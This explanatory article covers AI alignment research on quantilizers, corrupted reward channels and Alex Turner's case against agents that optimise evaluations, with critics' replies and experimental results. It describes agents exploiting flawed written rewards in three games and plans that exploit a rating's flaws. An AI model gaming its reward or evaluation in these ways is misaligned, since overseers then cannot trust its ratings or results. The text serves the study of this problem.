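If an agent quantilizes separately at each of five steps with q at 0.1, a sequence of actions can become 10⁵ times as likely as it was in the trusted set. To keep the limit at 10 times, the agent has to rank and draw complete plans rather than individual actions.

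*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but in 5 of them that reward is false and the true reward is 0. An agent that divides its time evenly among the 100 states gets an average of at least 0.9 × 95/100, or about 0.86 per step, while one that stays in the state showing the highest reward may get nothing. The guarantee can be much weaker when the agent can't stay in a rewarding state and spends most of its time travelling between such states.

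### Quantilizers in practice

Carey tested the idea on three games in which the reward differed from the true goal. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations instead of drawing plans at decision time.

| Game | Written reward | True goal | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
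| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay up and travel far | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

Agents trained to maximise the written reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Video Pinball was the only game covered by the theoretical guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. But the guarantee applies to exact draws from the top fraction, which a network trained on a few hundred demonstrations only approximates. The research organisation Forethought, in a discussion on its newsletter, calls the training of quantilizers an open problem.

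### Turner's case against optimising evaluations

All these methods still use an agent that searches for highly rated plans, and are meant to limit the damage when the ratings are wrong. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the design itself is the problem. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

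Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds an agent whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest predicted number of diamonds. A plan can score highly because it would produce many diamonds or because it exploits a flaw in the prediction, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first kind. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a long enough plan that exploits some flaw almost certainly exists, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. Shrinking the estimates towards a prior doesn't remove the problem, because a wide search also finds plans for which the prior is wrong.

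This argument is about an agent whose whole purpose is a high rating. It doesn't require the agent to tamper with anything, and the rating can be a calculation inside the agent, as it is in an ordinary planner. Turner doesn't object to using ratings in training, or to an agent that thinks of five plans and takes the one that looks best.

Turner illustrates the alternative with two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first. As the second child learns how his mother judges his plans, he finds some that she overrates, such as spending time near a gym teacher she has a crush on. The first child has no reason to pursue such plans, because they involve no work.

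### Replies and answers

Critics reply that the first child's values also have to be taught, and that the teaching can go wrong. If training occasionally rewards an agent for pictures of diamonds because the trainer mistook them for real ones, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them just as effectively. Similarly, a child might learn to value difficult courses and enrol in harder and harder ones while his grades fall. On this view, Turner compares a flawed rating with a successfully taught value, when he should compare it with a value that was also taught imperfectly.

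Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect the way a rating does. One pupil may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, yet both do well at school. A small flaw in a rating is more dangerous, because the agent searches for whichever plan exploits it most. Critics doubt that the difference is so sharp. An agent that values diamonds and wants to make them cheaply must decide how many impurities a diamond can contain. Its search for savings will then push it toward borderline cases of what it counts as a diamond.

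Another objection, from Turner, is that people rarely compare more than a few plans, and so seldom come across one they badly overrate. Critics respond that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make a capable agent safe, because its plans aren't random and the risk depends on how it generates them.

If one in a million of a generator's plans exploits a flaw in the rating, and such plans always get the top rating, an agent that picks the best of three plans will pick one about 3 times in a million. An agent that picks the best of 10 million will almost always pick one. But if training has taught the generator to produce plans that get high ratings, half of its plans might exploit a flaw, and the best of three would then be one of those 88% of the time. An agent that picks the best of N independent plans is at most N times as likely to choose any given plan as the generator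 is to produce it. This resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, with the generator as the trusted set.

Turner answers that an agent can also choose what to think about. An agent that values diamonds can predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgement would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids that search. An agent that values only the rating has no reason to avoid it. Turner accepts that the first agent can still make mistakes, just as a child who wants to work harder might read about brain surgery and ask a friend to operate on him.

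Critics add that an agent that avoids wide searches may be outcompeted by another developer's agent that considers more plans. Turner thinks the careful agent would have the advantage, because it wouldn't put effort into defending its ratings against its own search. Critics also argue that a rating only needs to be good enough that the particular agent can't exploit it, and that it can be based on the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

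### What would settle it

Both sides accept that searching widely for plans that score well on a fixed, flawed rating leads to bad outcomes. They disagree about whether learned values would be more reliable under equally strong search, and whether an agent can foresee where its own judgement will fail.

In the tests by Yu, Wu and Block, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell to 1.7% when the reward model was used to select among 512 answers, although the answers weren't written to exploit its errors. In Metaworld, a larger search likewise gave the robot planner higher-scoring plans, but it didn't solve more tasks. The results on GSM8K show that a designer can make a rating considerably more robust, but only against answers sampled without regard to its weaknesses. An agent that studied the rating and the penalty together would be a harder test.

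On the disputed part, both sides argue largely from examples of human behavior. Turner notes that some people do care about working hard and don't spend their lives looking for ways to deceive themselves about it. Critics point out that people who consider relatively few plans still talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. A more direct test would be to train one agent to value an outcome and another to seek a high rating for it, then give both more time to search. If Turner is right, the second agent's true results should start to fall while the first agent's keep improving.

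A designer whose planner has explicit payoffs can already apply part of this argument by limiting the search to plans from a source that rarely produces harmful ones. Turner doubts even quantilization, because if plans are drawn uniformly from all possible plans, there may be no top-scoring fraction made up mostly of good ones. The method is more promising when the plans come from people who have done the task safely many times.
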